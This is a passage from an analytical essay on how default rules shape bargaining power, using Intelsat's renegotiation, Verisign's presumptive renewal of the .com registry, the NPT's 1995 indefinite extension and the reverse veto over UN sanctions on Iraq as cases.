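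The United States first proposed much more modest changes than those in the final terms. In October 1967 it suggested capping any member's vote at 50 per cent. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, describes plans to keep Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and to create an annual assembly of minor importance.

| | Interim terms (1964) | Permanent terms (1973) |
|---|---|---|
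| American vote | 61.0 per cent at first, with a floor of about half | At most 40 per cent, whatever its share of ownership |
| Management | Comsat, with no end date | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition until 1979 |
| Forum for all governments | None | An assembly with one vote for each country |
| Separate regional systems | No procedure, and a stated aim of a single system | Members may set them up after a review |

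The cap ended Comsat's ability to pass ordinary decisions alone. Washburn said that Comsat also gave up its veto, although a member with 40 per cent could still block any decision that needed more than 60 per cent. He recalled that an amendment to the agreements needed the support of about 80 per cent of the countries, regardless of their weighted votes, which made the agreements difficult for anyone to change.

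Comsat gave up management more slowly, continuing to run the satellites under contract for six years while Intelsat's staff took over finance and some administration. After that, the staff were to contract out the operating work "to the maximum extent practicable", and Washburn expected this to give Comsat a role for a long time. Even so, it seemed to him that James McCormick, Comsat's chairman during part of the talks, took the outcome as a personal defeat.

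### Who gained from the default

The United States gained from the default because Comsat kept its majority of the votes and its role as manager for three extra years. According to Forethought, American negotiators in 1964 had tried to make the interim period as long as possible because they expected their technological lead to shrink.

The American government cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. AT&T, which then carried almost all international calls from the United States, was working on medium-altitude satellites that would have needed expensive ground stations and mainly served rich countries. The government successfully pushed for satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator. These need simpler ground stations, which suited both poorer countries and the American armed forces. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every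 continent by 1969, so the system was already in operation when the other members could renegotiate.

It is harder to show that the United States delayed the talks on purpose. Washburn attributed the delay to the difficulty of deciding how far to internationalise the organisation. He had negotiated the settlement and was speaking fourteen years later to a history project about Comsat, so he had reason to present it well. But the dates partly support him, because more than half of the delay after January 1970 came after May 1971, when governments had agreed on a text and only had to sign it and bring it into force.

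The United States eventually gave up control of the system, even though the default favored it. A failed conference would have left the interim terms in place, so the United States could formally have refused every concession. It conceded because it needed the other members' cooperation. A global system required ground stations in their countries, and a large part of the American aim was to win political goodwill by building the system with them. Washburn thought Comsat's managers saw change as inevitable as more countries joined. They also expected other countries' use of the system to grow faster than Comsat's, which would have weakened its claim to a majority.

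The promise to renegotiate could not force these concessions, since the United States risked little under the treaty if the talks failed. But it brought every member to a conference on a known date, with a permanent international organisation already among the options. The State Department had foreseen in 1964 that Europe might ask for something like this, so the United States knowingly traded later control for control at the start. The default gave it three more years of that initial control.

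The promise was probably not the only cause, because the other members' growing numbers and traffic would have created pressure for change without it. The number of members needed to approve the new terms also mattered. Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect with the signatures of two-thirds of the members, so a few reluctant governments could not hold it up. Euratom's temporary regime, which only a unanimous vote can replace, has lasted for decades.

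### How exclusive the system was

The preamble of the 1964 agreement set out a single global system as an aim. None of the fifteen articles expressly forbids a member to launch its own satellites, although Forethought writes that the interim agreements disallowed regional systems. The committee could refuse a ground station access to Intelsat's satellites, but that would not stop a country that had other satellites to use. The system was exclusive mainly because the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology.

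As that advantage shrank, Europe asked for a formal right to separate systems. An American memorandum of November 1968 in the National Archives describes a proposal for regional satellites that would not need approval from Intelsat's governing body, and recommends that Comsat vote against it. The compromise was Article XIV(d) of the permanent agreement. A country planning a regional system had to submit its technical details to Intelsat's board, which then advised the assembly on whether the system would be technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would cause Intelsat significant economic harm.

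Delegates argued at length over what should happen if the assembly objected. A letter written during the negotiations, since published by the State Department, warned that the wording was ambiguous. The ambiguity affected assurances the United States had already given European ministers, whose cooperation it wanted in its space programme after Apollo. Washburn said the delegates finally agreed that the assembly's findings would be recommendations, with no sanctions for ignoring them.

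The United States had opposed any separate system when the talks began, but by 1985 its communications regulator had approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Washburn pointed out that the country could go ahead with them even if the assembly found them harmful.

He also objected to calling Intelsat a monopoly, because submarine telephone cables had competed with it from the beginning. Among satellite operators, Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communication for more than a decade. The Soviet Union launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, followed in the 1980s by regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab states' ArabSat.

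Washburn predicted in 1985 that fibre-optic cables would challenge Intelsat more than separate satellites would, and in the 1990s Intelsat lost its telephone traffic between fixed points to cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in developed countries. Its rules against price discrimination extended the lower prices to developing countries, which it could otherwise have charged much more because they had fewer alternatives. Developed countries lost interest in supporting the arrangement, and the United States had less need of it after the Cold War. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

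## The .com registry agreement and its presumption of renewal

Verisign, an American company, holds the exclusive right to run the registry for internet addresses that end in .com. Its contract lasts six years and renews each time unless an arbitrator or court has found a serious breach and Verisign has then disobeyed the ruling. Nobody can change the terms without Verisign's consent, whereas Intelsat's members could end Comsat's control by agreeing on new terms among themselves. In 2024 the US government wanted lower .com prices but could not get Verisign to agree. The current term runs until 30 November 2030, when it will renew by default.

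### Why .com has a single operator

A registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com, which computers use to find the right website. If two companies kept separate lists, they could sell the same name to different customers, so each ending needs one operator at a time. Verisign runs the .com registry and sells names wholesale to registrars, which sell them to businesses and individuals. There were 161.0 million .com names at the end of 2025, according to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 386.9 Million Domain Name Registrations*.

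This explains why .com has one operator, but not why that operator should always be the same company. Verisign runs .com under two agreements. One is with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. The other is a "cooperative agreement" with the US government that dates from 1992. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, oversees it. According to NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement*, it once also covered .net, .org and the central file that lists all domain endings, but it now covers only .com.

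### The renewal clause in the ICANN contract

ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* (2024) names Verisign as the sole operator of the .com registry from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2030. The agreement "shall be renewed" at the end of that term and each later term unless a particular series of events has already occurred.

ICANN must send Verisign written notice that describes the breach, and Verisign has thirty days to correct it. If it doesn't, executives from both sides must try to settle the dispute. ICANN can then take the dispute to three arbitrators in Los Angeles. The arbitrators or a court must find a "fundamental and material breach". Even then, Verisign would keep the contract and get another six years if it obeyed the ruling within ten days, or within whatever time the ruling allows.

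The agreement lists the provisions whose breach can prevent renewal. They cover ICANN's policies, technical standards, the approval of new services, fees, the price cap and orders to perform the contract. The list omits the duties to deposit backup copies of the registry's data and to give all registrars equal access, as well as the ban on Verisign acting as a .com registrar. Breaching one of these terms is not enough by itself to prevent renewal, but ICANN could ask arbitrators to enforce them and might argue that defying the arbitrators' order was a listed breach.

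ICANN can terminate the contract mid-term on almost the same grounds on which it can refuse renewal, so the end of a term gives it almost no extra power. The survival formula doesn't fit this arrangement, because no majority on ICANN's board, however large, can end the right. Verisign (2020) told investors that it had a "presumptive" right of renewal.

The renewal clause is also hard to change. ICANN's policy process binds Verisign on many subjects but cannot alter the terms for renewal or termination. When the contract renews, its terms are updated to resemble those of the five largest generic domains, except for the terms on price and renewal. Any other amendment needs Verisign's signature, and the US government must approve changes to the renewal and termination clauses.

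### The government's agreement

The cooperative agreement also continues by default. Under NTIA's *Amendment 35* (2018), it renews for six years unless the Department of Commerce gives Verisign written notice of non-renewal 120 days before the term ends. The Department needs no reason. The last day for notice was 2 August 2024, and the next will be 2 August 2030. The amendment says "within" 120 days, which could also mean at any time during the last 120 days of the term, but critics treated 2 August 2024 as the deadline and the government wrote to Verisign on that date.

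The agreement used to expire by default. Under NTIA's *Amendment 34*, signed in 2016, it would have ended on 30 November 2018 unless the Department chose to extend it. The 2018 amendment extended it and reversed the default for later terms. It also required Verisign's consent for every future change, so the government can no longer restore the old price limit by itself, as CircleID pointed out.

The consequences of non-renewal weaken the government's position further. If the cooperative agreement ends, "nothing shall prevent Verisign from operating the .com TLD" (top-level domain) under its ICANN contract. Notice of non-renewal would end the government's oversight and leave the monopoly in place. The price cap would remain in the ICANN contract, but ICANN and Verisign could then agree to remove it without asking the government. Voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model face a similar problem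 when the fall-back budget is zero.

| | ICANN contract | Cooperative agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act to end it | ICANN | Department of Commerce |
| What it must prove | An uncorrected, fundamental breach of a listed duty, then failure to obey the ruling | Nothing |
| To whom | Arbitrators or a court | Nobody; it only has to notify Verisign |
| By when | Before 30 November 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
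| What follows | ICANN can appoint another operator | Verisign keeps .com without government oversight |

ICANN has no fixed date for starting a case. If the arbitrators had not ruled by 30 November 2030, the contract would renew while the case went on, though ICANN could still terminate it later if the arbitrators then made the finding that would have prevented renewal. ICANN bears the burden of proof, so Verisign never has to show that it is the best operator available or that its price is fair.

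### Competitive rebidding

With competitive rebidding, the contract ends on its expiry date. To win it again, the holder must persuade ICANN that its offer beats its rivals' on price and quality, even if it has done nothing wrong. ICANN ran such a competition for .net in 2005. Verisign won it, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2007).

The .net contract that followed allowed new bids only after a final ruling by a court or arbitrator, so Verisign faced competition once and then received similar protection. Courthouse News reported that the contract's price caps expired at the end of 2006. The current .net contract allows rises of 10 per cent a year. The wholesale price will reach $12.00 in March 2027, more than a dollar above .com's, according to *net steigt auf zwölf Dollar und zieht damit klar an .com vorbei* (2026) in the German newsletter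 Domain Brief. One round of bidding did not keep the price of .net low, but regular rebidding might do better, because a holder that raised its price sharply would risk losing the next competition. Without bids for .com, nobody has direct evidence of what another operator would charge.

### The antitrust case

The Coalition for ICANN Transparency, a group that included website owners, sued Verisign over the .com and .net contracts. The district court dismissed the suit three times, according to a law blog post by Cameron. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, reversed the dismissal on 5 June 2009.

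A court held that the automatic renewal term in Verisign's .com contract with ICANN could be an unlawful restraint on trade, because a coalition had alleged that the two conspired to restrain competition (Sturmer, 2009, *Internet Name Registrar Could Have Violated Antitrust Law to Get Contracts*). The court held that the 7 per cent price rises could also be unlawful, because the coalition alleged that they exceeded what a competitive market would produce. It rejected the same challenge to the .net terms because Verisign had obtained them through competitive bidding.

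The coalition also alleged that, to secure the .com contract, Verisign had pressured ICANN by paying lobbyists and bloggers, packing ICANN's public meetings with supporters, planting hostile news stories and threatening lawsuits. The district court had treated these claims as an attack on Verisign's litigation, which antitrust law protects. The appeals court held that the protection did not cover the other alleged harassment, and let a claim of attempted monopolisation proceed.

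At that stage, the court had to assume that the allegations were true and decide whether the alleged conduct would break the law. It did not find that Verisign had conspired with anyone, and it did not declare presumptive renewal illegal in itself. In its *Petition for Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2009), Verisign answered that the government had reviewed the terms for their effects on competition, security and stability. Domain Name Wire reported in July 2010 that the court had refused a rehearing, and the case returned to the district court. The clause remained in later .com contracts.

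An antitrust suit is still one of the few ways for outsiders to challenge Verisign's tenure. The ICANN contract gives no rights to registrars or domain name owners, but the 2018 amendment states that the government's approval is not intended to exempt Verisign from antitrust law.

### What happened in 2024

In 2012 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment Number Thirty-Two* capped the wholesale price of a .com name at $7.85 a year. The 2018 amendment allowed ICANN and Verisign to raise the cap by up to 7 per cent in each of the last four years of every six-year period. The government reasoned that country domains, new domain endings and social media had given people more alternatives to .com. By 2024 the cap was $10.26, about 31 per cent above the 2012 cap.

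In June 2024 the American Economic Liberties Project (2024), which campaigns against monopolies, asked NTIA not to renew the cooperative agreement, so that other companies could bid for .com. Non-renewal alone would not have opened .com to bidding, because Verisign would still have had its ICANN contract. The group calculated in *A Call for .Com-petition* that the price could reach $13.45 by the end of the next term, which it estimated was more than three times a fair price. In a letter to NTIA and the Justice Department, Senator Warren's office also objected to the price increases.

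On 2 August, the last day for notice, Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, wrote to Verisign that NTIA intended to renew the agreement, had questions about prices and was pleased that Verisign had agreed to discuss them (Davidson, 2024). NTIA thus gave up the option of non-renewal before the talks had produced anything. But non-renewal would only have ended the government's own oversight, so keeping the option might not have won lower prices.

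ICANN also renewed its contract with Verisign that autumn. Tucows' *Proposed Renewal of the Registry Agreement for .COM* (2024), a comment from a large registrar, supported most of the draft but objected to the built-in price rises and backed calls for an economic study. ICANN and Verisign signed on 25 November. Four days later, NTIA's *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) announced that the talks had failed. NTIA believed that a price cut "would be in the best interest of the public" but could not change the cooperative agreement without Verisign's consent. It let that agreement renew because prices could rise further without it.

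### Security, investment and prices

Verisign (2026) announced in April that the wholesale price of a .com name will rise from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November 2026, the first increase of the new term. The contract allows three more before it expires. If the number of names stays at 161 million, this increase will eventually add about $114 million to Verisign's annual revenue.

Verisign was already very profitable. In 2025 it earned operating income of $1.12 billion on revenue of $1.66 billion, a margin of about 67 per cent (Verisign, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026 the margin was between 68 and 69 per cent, based on figures in MarketBeat's *VeriSign Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Operating costs in 2025 were about $540 million, or roughly $3 for each .com and .net name. This measure is crude, because it includes all of the company's costs and a rival might spend more or less, but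 it suggests that the campaigners' estimate of a fair price, below $4.50, was not absurd.

The main argument for the presumption is that .com is too important to disrupt. NTIA says that the registry handles an average of more than 300 billion queries a day despite many cyberattacks, and calls Verisign "a responsible steward". Verisign reports that it has kept .com and .net available without interruption for 28 years. Defenders of the presumption also argue that a company will invest more in a secure system if it expects to keep the contract. In its *Response to Petition for Hearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2009), the Coalition for ICANN Transparency disputed that such investment required a guaranteed right to renewal, and pointed out that ICANN had twice put other registries out to bid.

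Verisign's record supports the claim that it runs the system well, but it cannot show whether the guarantee is the reason. The 28 years include the 2005 competition for .net, which did not interrupt the service. However, Verisign won that competition, and .net is far smaller than .com, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if .com changed hands. In 2025 Verisign returned over $1.1 billion to shareholders, about twice its operating costs, which makes it hard to argue that it needs higher prices to pay for security. Investors might accept a lower return because of the guarantee, but the present price terms do not pass any such saving on to customers.

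The ICANN contract already prepares for a change of operator by requiring Verisign to deposit registry data every day with an independent agent, in a form that a successor could use, and to help with the transfer if ICANN terminates the contract. Euratom's Supply Agency had no such arrangement for its fuel contracts. The .com contract lacks a fixed runway, the time between a refusal to renew and the date on which the right ends. A runway of a year or two would give a new operator time to test its systems while Verisign kept .com working, and would reduce the risk of a handover without guaranteeing Verisign's tenure.

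## The 1995 decision to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without limit

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, all members promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and to cooperate on civil nuclear technology. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how much longer it would last, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

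The five nuclear-weapon states may keep weapons that the other members have given up, so the decision on the treaty's duration also determined how long that difference would last. This is not an exclusive right in the strict sense, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and many members deny that it entitles anyone to nuclear weapons. Even China, one of the five, said in 1995 that the extension should not perpetuate their "prerogative". The US government and Verisign could change the default in the .com cooperative agreement on their own, whereas the five needed the votes of states that the treaty restricts.

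### A compromise between permanence and a fixed term

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty between 1965 and 1968, and both wanted it to last indefinitely. Their drafts allowed a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, a 1989 article by Graham, the top lawyer of the US arms control agency, describes how other governments resisted. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that would imprison future generations. Switzerland wanted a fixed term followed by a conference on renewal, arguing that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arsenals. West Germany also opposed unlimited duration, and Spain proposed 20 years.

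In October 1967 Italy suggested that the treaty run for a fixed number of years and then renew automatically for terms of the same length. Any government could leave at the end of a term by giving six months' notice. This was a default-continue rule that applied country by country, with no collective vote. Graham thought it would have avoided the main danger of an ordinary expiry date, which is that governments expecting the treaty to end on a known day would feel pressure to be ready to obtain nuclear weapons immediately afterwards.

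The two superpowers presented their compromise on 18 January 1968, and it became Article X.2. The Office of the Chief State Law Adviser of South Africa (1994), in *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT*, traced the clause to the Italian proposal. The negotiators had replaced the automatic renewal with a conference.

### What the members could decide

Article X.2 required the conference to decide whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended "for an additional fixed period or periods". Any option needed a majority of all members, which in 1995 meant 90 of 178 votes.

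Every option listed in the article extended the treaty. The conference had no power to end it immediately, and the article had no rule for what would happen if the conference failed to agree. Graham concluded that in that case the treaty would continue until a majority decided otherwise. He noted that no government in the negotiations had argued for ending the treaty after 25 years, and that Egypt had accepted the clause only on the condition that it could not end the treaty at that point. But India and Nigeria told the United Nations in 1988 that the treaty would expire in 1995. George Fischer, in a 1971 book that Graham cites, had read the negotiating record as allowing a majority to end the treaty after 25 years.

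Graham's reading suited his own government, which wanted the treaty made permanent, but the record supports it fairly well. The gap is much like the one in Euratom's Article 76, except that the NPT named no court to fill it. If the conference had ended without a decision, some governments might have concluded that the treaty no longer bound them.

The treaty provided for only one extension conference, so the South African lawyers concluded that if members chose a single fixed period, the treaty would end automatically when that period ran out. They mentioned a rival argument, that Article X.2 would then reapply, letting members choose again, but thought it stretched the text too far. On their reading, a majority could have ended the treaty by choosing a short period. Graham accepted that even a one-week extension would be technically allowed, though contrary to the spirit of the clause.

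If members chose several periods, they also had to decide how one would follow another, and the South African opinion described two mechanisms. Under the "negative" mechanism, each period follows automatically unless a majority votes to stop, which is a default-continue rule. Under the "positive" mechanism, the treaty lapses unless a majority votes for the next period. The lawyers thought either would be lawful. The table applies the options to 25-year periods and a membership of 178.

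| Choice in 1995 | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty continues, and ending it needs every member's consent |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends |
| Several periods, negative mechanism | The treaty continues unless 90 members vote to end it |
| Several periods, positive mechanism | The treaty ends unless 90 members vote to continue it |
| Repeat of Article X.2, proposed by Venezuela | A new conference chooses among the same options |

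Indefinite extension allowed any member, including each of the five nuclear-weapon states, to block an end to the treaty. Members could still withdraw individually.

### Counting supporters instead of votes

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995 with 175 members taking part. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report by a disarmament research group, counted positions in the 116 opening speeches. Seventy-eight states supported indefinite extension. Ten made other proposals, among them China, which would accept either indefinite extension or successive periods of at least 25 years. Seven Arab states opposed indefinite extension as long as Israel stayed outside the treaty, three others simply opposed it, and 18 gave no preference.

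The states that wanted a limited extension could not agree on its form. Nigeria asked for a single fixed period but said the treaty should not lapse when that period ended. Indonesia at first wanted each renewal tied to specific disarmament agreements. South Africa had earlier argued for successive periods with a positive vote each time, but it won too little support among developing countries and faced almost weekly approaches from the United States and others. It switched to indefinite extension less than a month before the conference. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, told delegates that South Africa could not accept ending the treaty, whether through a fixed period or conditions that members might fail to meet.

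The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the conference. Its traditional leaders tried to unite the 97 members present behind extending the treaty in 25-year periods, but many had already publicly supported a permanent extension, and Benin led the opposition. Indonesia and ten other states then submitted the 25-year proposal without the movement's backing. Their text used the negative mechanism, which would have put less pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states than South Africa's earlier idea.

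Canada meanwhile gathered signatures for a one-sentence text making the treaty permanent, but in the middle of the third week it still had fewer than 90. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists 103 sponsors for the text at the deadline of 5 May and eight more afterwards, while Indonesia's proposal ended with 14. South Africa and some other supporters of permanence never signed Canada's text because they wanted stronger reviews of the treaty first. Mexico's rival text combined permanence with recommendations on disarmament, and a significant number of states would have preferred it to Canada's if the talks on reviews had collapsed.

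The treaty's members could not agree on how to hold a vote. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, asked them instead to accept that a majority existed. The decision, published by the United Nations, extends the treaty indefinitely "as a majority exists" for doing so. His first draft had said "consensus", but several non-aligned states objected. On 11 May he asked whether anyone opposed the final text, heard no objection and declared it adopted.

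Malaysia's delegate then denied there had been a consensus and said a secret ballot would have gone the other way. Iran's delegate said the nuclear states and their allies had sought support "by any means possible", so Malaysia had some reason to distrust public signatures. But Canada's proposal had at least 111 sponsors. Even if no other state had voted for permanent extension, 22 sponsors would have had to switch sides in a secret ballot to defeat the proposal, and South Africa would probably have voted for it too.

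### The price of avoiding a vote

Supporters of a permanent extension had enough votes to win, but they were nervous about the unresolved voting procedure. Many also feared that forcing the decision through would weaken the treaty's authority. The states without nuclear weapons could therefore still bargain after Canada had found a majority for permanent extension, and they obtained two further decisions and a resolution on the Middle East.

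The decision on reviews kept the existing five-yearly conferences and added longer preparatory meetings to discuss substance. It also required the conferences to consider future steps as well as past conduct. The decision on principles and objectives called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. Only the test ban had a deadline, which France accepted reluctantly. Governments completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not taken effect.

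The resolution called on all states in the Middle East to join the NPT and to work for a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Arab governments had wanted it to name Israel, but they accepted milder wording when the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to sponsor the resolution. Kimball and Rydell (2020) argue in *The NPT in 1995* that members had to address this issue to extend the treaty without a vote.

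The nuclear powers made some concessions before the conference. In January the United States gave up its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years. Britain and France dropped their requests for exceptions to the ban on 6 April, eleven days before the opening. The timing suggests that the coming decision helped bring about these concessions, although the end of the Cold War and more than a year of test-ban talks may also have contributed.

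Members left New York with different views of what they had agreed. Iran called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". Nzo had described the principles as a yardstick and said they were not conditions that could end the treaty. The text supports Nzo's reading, because the extension decision refers to the other two decisions but attaches no consequence to breaking them. Graham had argued that the conference could not impose conditions without amending the treaty, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment.

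Most members without nuclear weapons could not credibly threaten to refuse an extension, because they relied on the treaty to keep their neighbours from acquiring them. Their position was much like that of voters in Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model who would get a budget of zero if they rejected the proposal.

### Review conferences after 1995

Article X.2 let a majority of members decide on the treaty's extension, and none of the five nuclear powers had a veto. Since 1995 the other members have had to rely on review conferences, which need consensus to adopt a final document, so each nuclear power can keep criticism of itself out of that document.

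The new reviews nevertheless produced promises at first, as members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on 22 actions in 2010. The conferences of 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended without agreement on substance. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the last three each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to Ukraine, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*, and in 2026 the main dispute was between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme.

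The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward for adoption. Negotiators had already weakened the draft to try to reach agreement. According to an AFP report in Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they had deleted a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, which had expired in February. The Mexican delegation (2026) complained in its closing statement that the conference had shown no willingness to adopt new disarmament measures or even to reaffirm old ones.

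Mexico also insisted that the members' obligations did not depend on a final document. This protects the treaty when a conference fails, but it also means that a nuclear power loses little by making one fail. In June the Russian foreign ministry said the lack of a final document was no tragedy, according to the news agency RIA Novosti. BASIC's *The False Binary* (2026), a policy brief written before the conference, argued that members could choose other outcomes when they could not reach a comprehensive agreement. Such outcomes might record what most members want, but they would not give those members a vote on the treaty's future.

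The treaty's permanence cannot fully explain these failures, because the conferences of 1980 and 1990 also ended without a final declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. Two of the four reviews before 1995 succeeded, compared with two of the six since.

### Stability and leverage

Supporters of the 1995 decision value the certainty it created. In comments published by the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research organisation, they recall that it eased the nuclear-weapon states' anxiety and ended the need to keep deciding whether to have a treaty at all. Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than people once feared. In 1968 the US Atomic Energy Commission thought there might be as many as 28 nuclear powers, and there are now nine. In 1995, eight of the nine were already either recognised nuclear-weapon states or non-members with military nuclear programmes.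 The ninth, North Korea, later left the treaty and tested a bomb, so making the treaty permanent did not stop a determined member from leaving.

This record fits the case for permanence but does not prove it, because no member without nuclear weapons is known to have acquired them during the first 25 years either, when the treaty's long-term future was undecided. Governments may have refrained then because they expected an extension, and a firm expiry date might have changed their plans.

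Critics reply that the five recognized nuclear states lost their main reason to disarm. In 1995 Nigeria's delegate said that permanence removed the urge to negotiate quickly, and Syria's said that correcting the treaty's faults would now depend on the nuclear states' good faith. Warhead counts give this argument only limited support. Malaysia's delegate told the conference that the two largest arsenals had grown from 38,700 warheads in 1970 to 40,000 in 1995, so the prospect of a decision had not shrunk them over the treaty's first term as a whole. By January 2025 all nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in total, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But the United States and Russia made most of these cuts under their own agreements, and some countries are now enlarging their stockpiles.

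States without nuclear weapons can still threaten to withdraw. But a state that leaves loses the assurances that much of its civil nuclear trade depends on, and its departure may encourage a rival to build a bomb. A collective vote would have spread that risk among the members and set a date for bargaining.

Successive 25-year periods would have brought such a vote in 2020. Under Indonesia's negative mechanism, the vote would probably have given the members little leverage, because the five nuclear-weapon states would have known that a majority was unlikely to end a treaty it wanted to keep. Requiring a positive vote to continue the treaty would have put more pressure on the five, but it would also have been riskier. The pandemic delayed the 2020 review conference until August 2022, and a treaty that needed 90 or more votes to continue might have expired while its members could not meet.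 A clause like Intelsat's, which kept the old terms in force until new ones replaced them, could have prevented this, but the five would then have had less reason to make concessions before the deadline.

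## United Nations sanctions and the power to block their end

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT are also the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions on a government or armed group. Each of the five can veto the Council's decisions. Sanctions grant no exclusive rights, but the veto lets one permanent member keep them in force after all the others want to end them. The United States used this power to maintain the embargo on Iraq in the 1990s. The Council later put end dates on many sanctions, and in 2015 it adopted a resolution on Iran under which a veto would bring sanctions back.

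### The reverse veto

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, non-procedural decisions of the Security Council need nine of its fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Galbraith (2015) notes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that, in practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision. The ten elected members have no veto, but any seven members can block a decision by not voting for it.

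The UN Charter does not specify how a Security Council resolution ends. The Council can include an end date, but otherwise a resolution normally stays in force until the Council passes another one to end it. Any of the five permanent members can veto that later resolution, a power that the American law professor David Caron called the "reverse veto" in 1993.

The table compares the two defaults, assuming that permanent members use their vetoes.

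| Members' views | Sanctions with no end date | Sanctions with an end date |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent member wants to keep them, fourteen members want to end them | Continue | Lapse |
| One permanent member wants to end them, fourteen members want to keep them | Continue | Lapse |
| All five permanent members and three others want to keep them, seven members want to end them | Continue | Lapse |

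Caron thought the Council could avoid the reverse veto by writing a different voting rule for termination into the original resolution. He had in mind a supermajority with no veto. If twelve of the fifteen votes could end a measure, four members would have to act together to keep it, and the elected members would gain influence. Caron suggested this to a lawyer at a permanent member's UN mission, whose reaction was "quick and dismissive", according to Galbraith's 2015 blog post, *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*.

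Permanent members have reason to dislike the proposal, since each would lose its reverse veto. But each would also be protected from the reverse vetoes of the other four. A government that doubts whether sanctions are wise might vote for them more readily if it knew that no single rival could prolong them indefinitely.

### The embargo on Iraq

The Council imposed a near-total ban on trade and financial dealings with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The original aim was to make Iraq withdraw. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in February 1991, but in April the Council adopted Resolution 687, which kept the embargo and set new conditions for lifting it.

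The ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed the required steps to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days, taking into account the Iraqi government's overall policies and practices. Neither ban had an end date, so a review that produced no decision left the embargo in place.

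*Iraq Twelve Years of Sanctions*, a paper by the Geneva advocacy group GICJ, argues that these conditions were so vague that judging Iraq's compliance became a political decision. It says that US officials called the wording "constructive ambiguity". GICJ opposed the sanctions, but that doesn't weaken its point about the text, because Resolution 687 required the Council to agree that Iraq had disarmed. Any permanent member could refuse to agree, whatever the weapons inspectors reported.

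Among the Council's permanent members, Russia, France and China wanted to reward Iraq's progress with some relief from sanctions, and in 1998 Russia proposed that the Council formally recognise Iraq's compliance on nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain refused. They had reason for suspicion because Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995 and repeatedly obstructed inspectors. But the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view in a March 1997 speech that disarmament would be enough for the Council to lift sanctions. This reduced Iraq's incentive to cooperate, since the United States alone could keep the sanctions in place even if Iraq met the stated condition for lifting them.

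After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Much of the disarmament therefore took place long before the embargo ended. But nobody outside Iraq could be sure of this in the 1990s, and because the sanctions continued by default, Iraq bore the consequences of that uncertainty.

Under the oil-for-food programme, which began in 1996, Iraq could sell oil and use part of the proceeds to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods. The Security Council had to pass a new resolution about every six months to continue the programme. If members could not agree, the programme would lapse and the embargo would continue.

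Individual members could also block goods within the programme, because a committee of all fifteen Council members examined Iraq's purchases and any of them could put a contract on hold. By the spring of 2002 contracts worth $5 billion were on hold, and the United States and Britain were blocking about 90 per cent of them, according to *Sanctions Renewed on Iraq* (2002), an article by MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East. The Council then agreed on a list of goods with possible military uses, so that other civilian goods could pass more easily. Russia accepted the list after long negotiations, and in late March the United States released more than $200 million of Russian contracts. Members could thus use holds both to keep dangerous goods out of Iraq and to bargain with each other.

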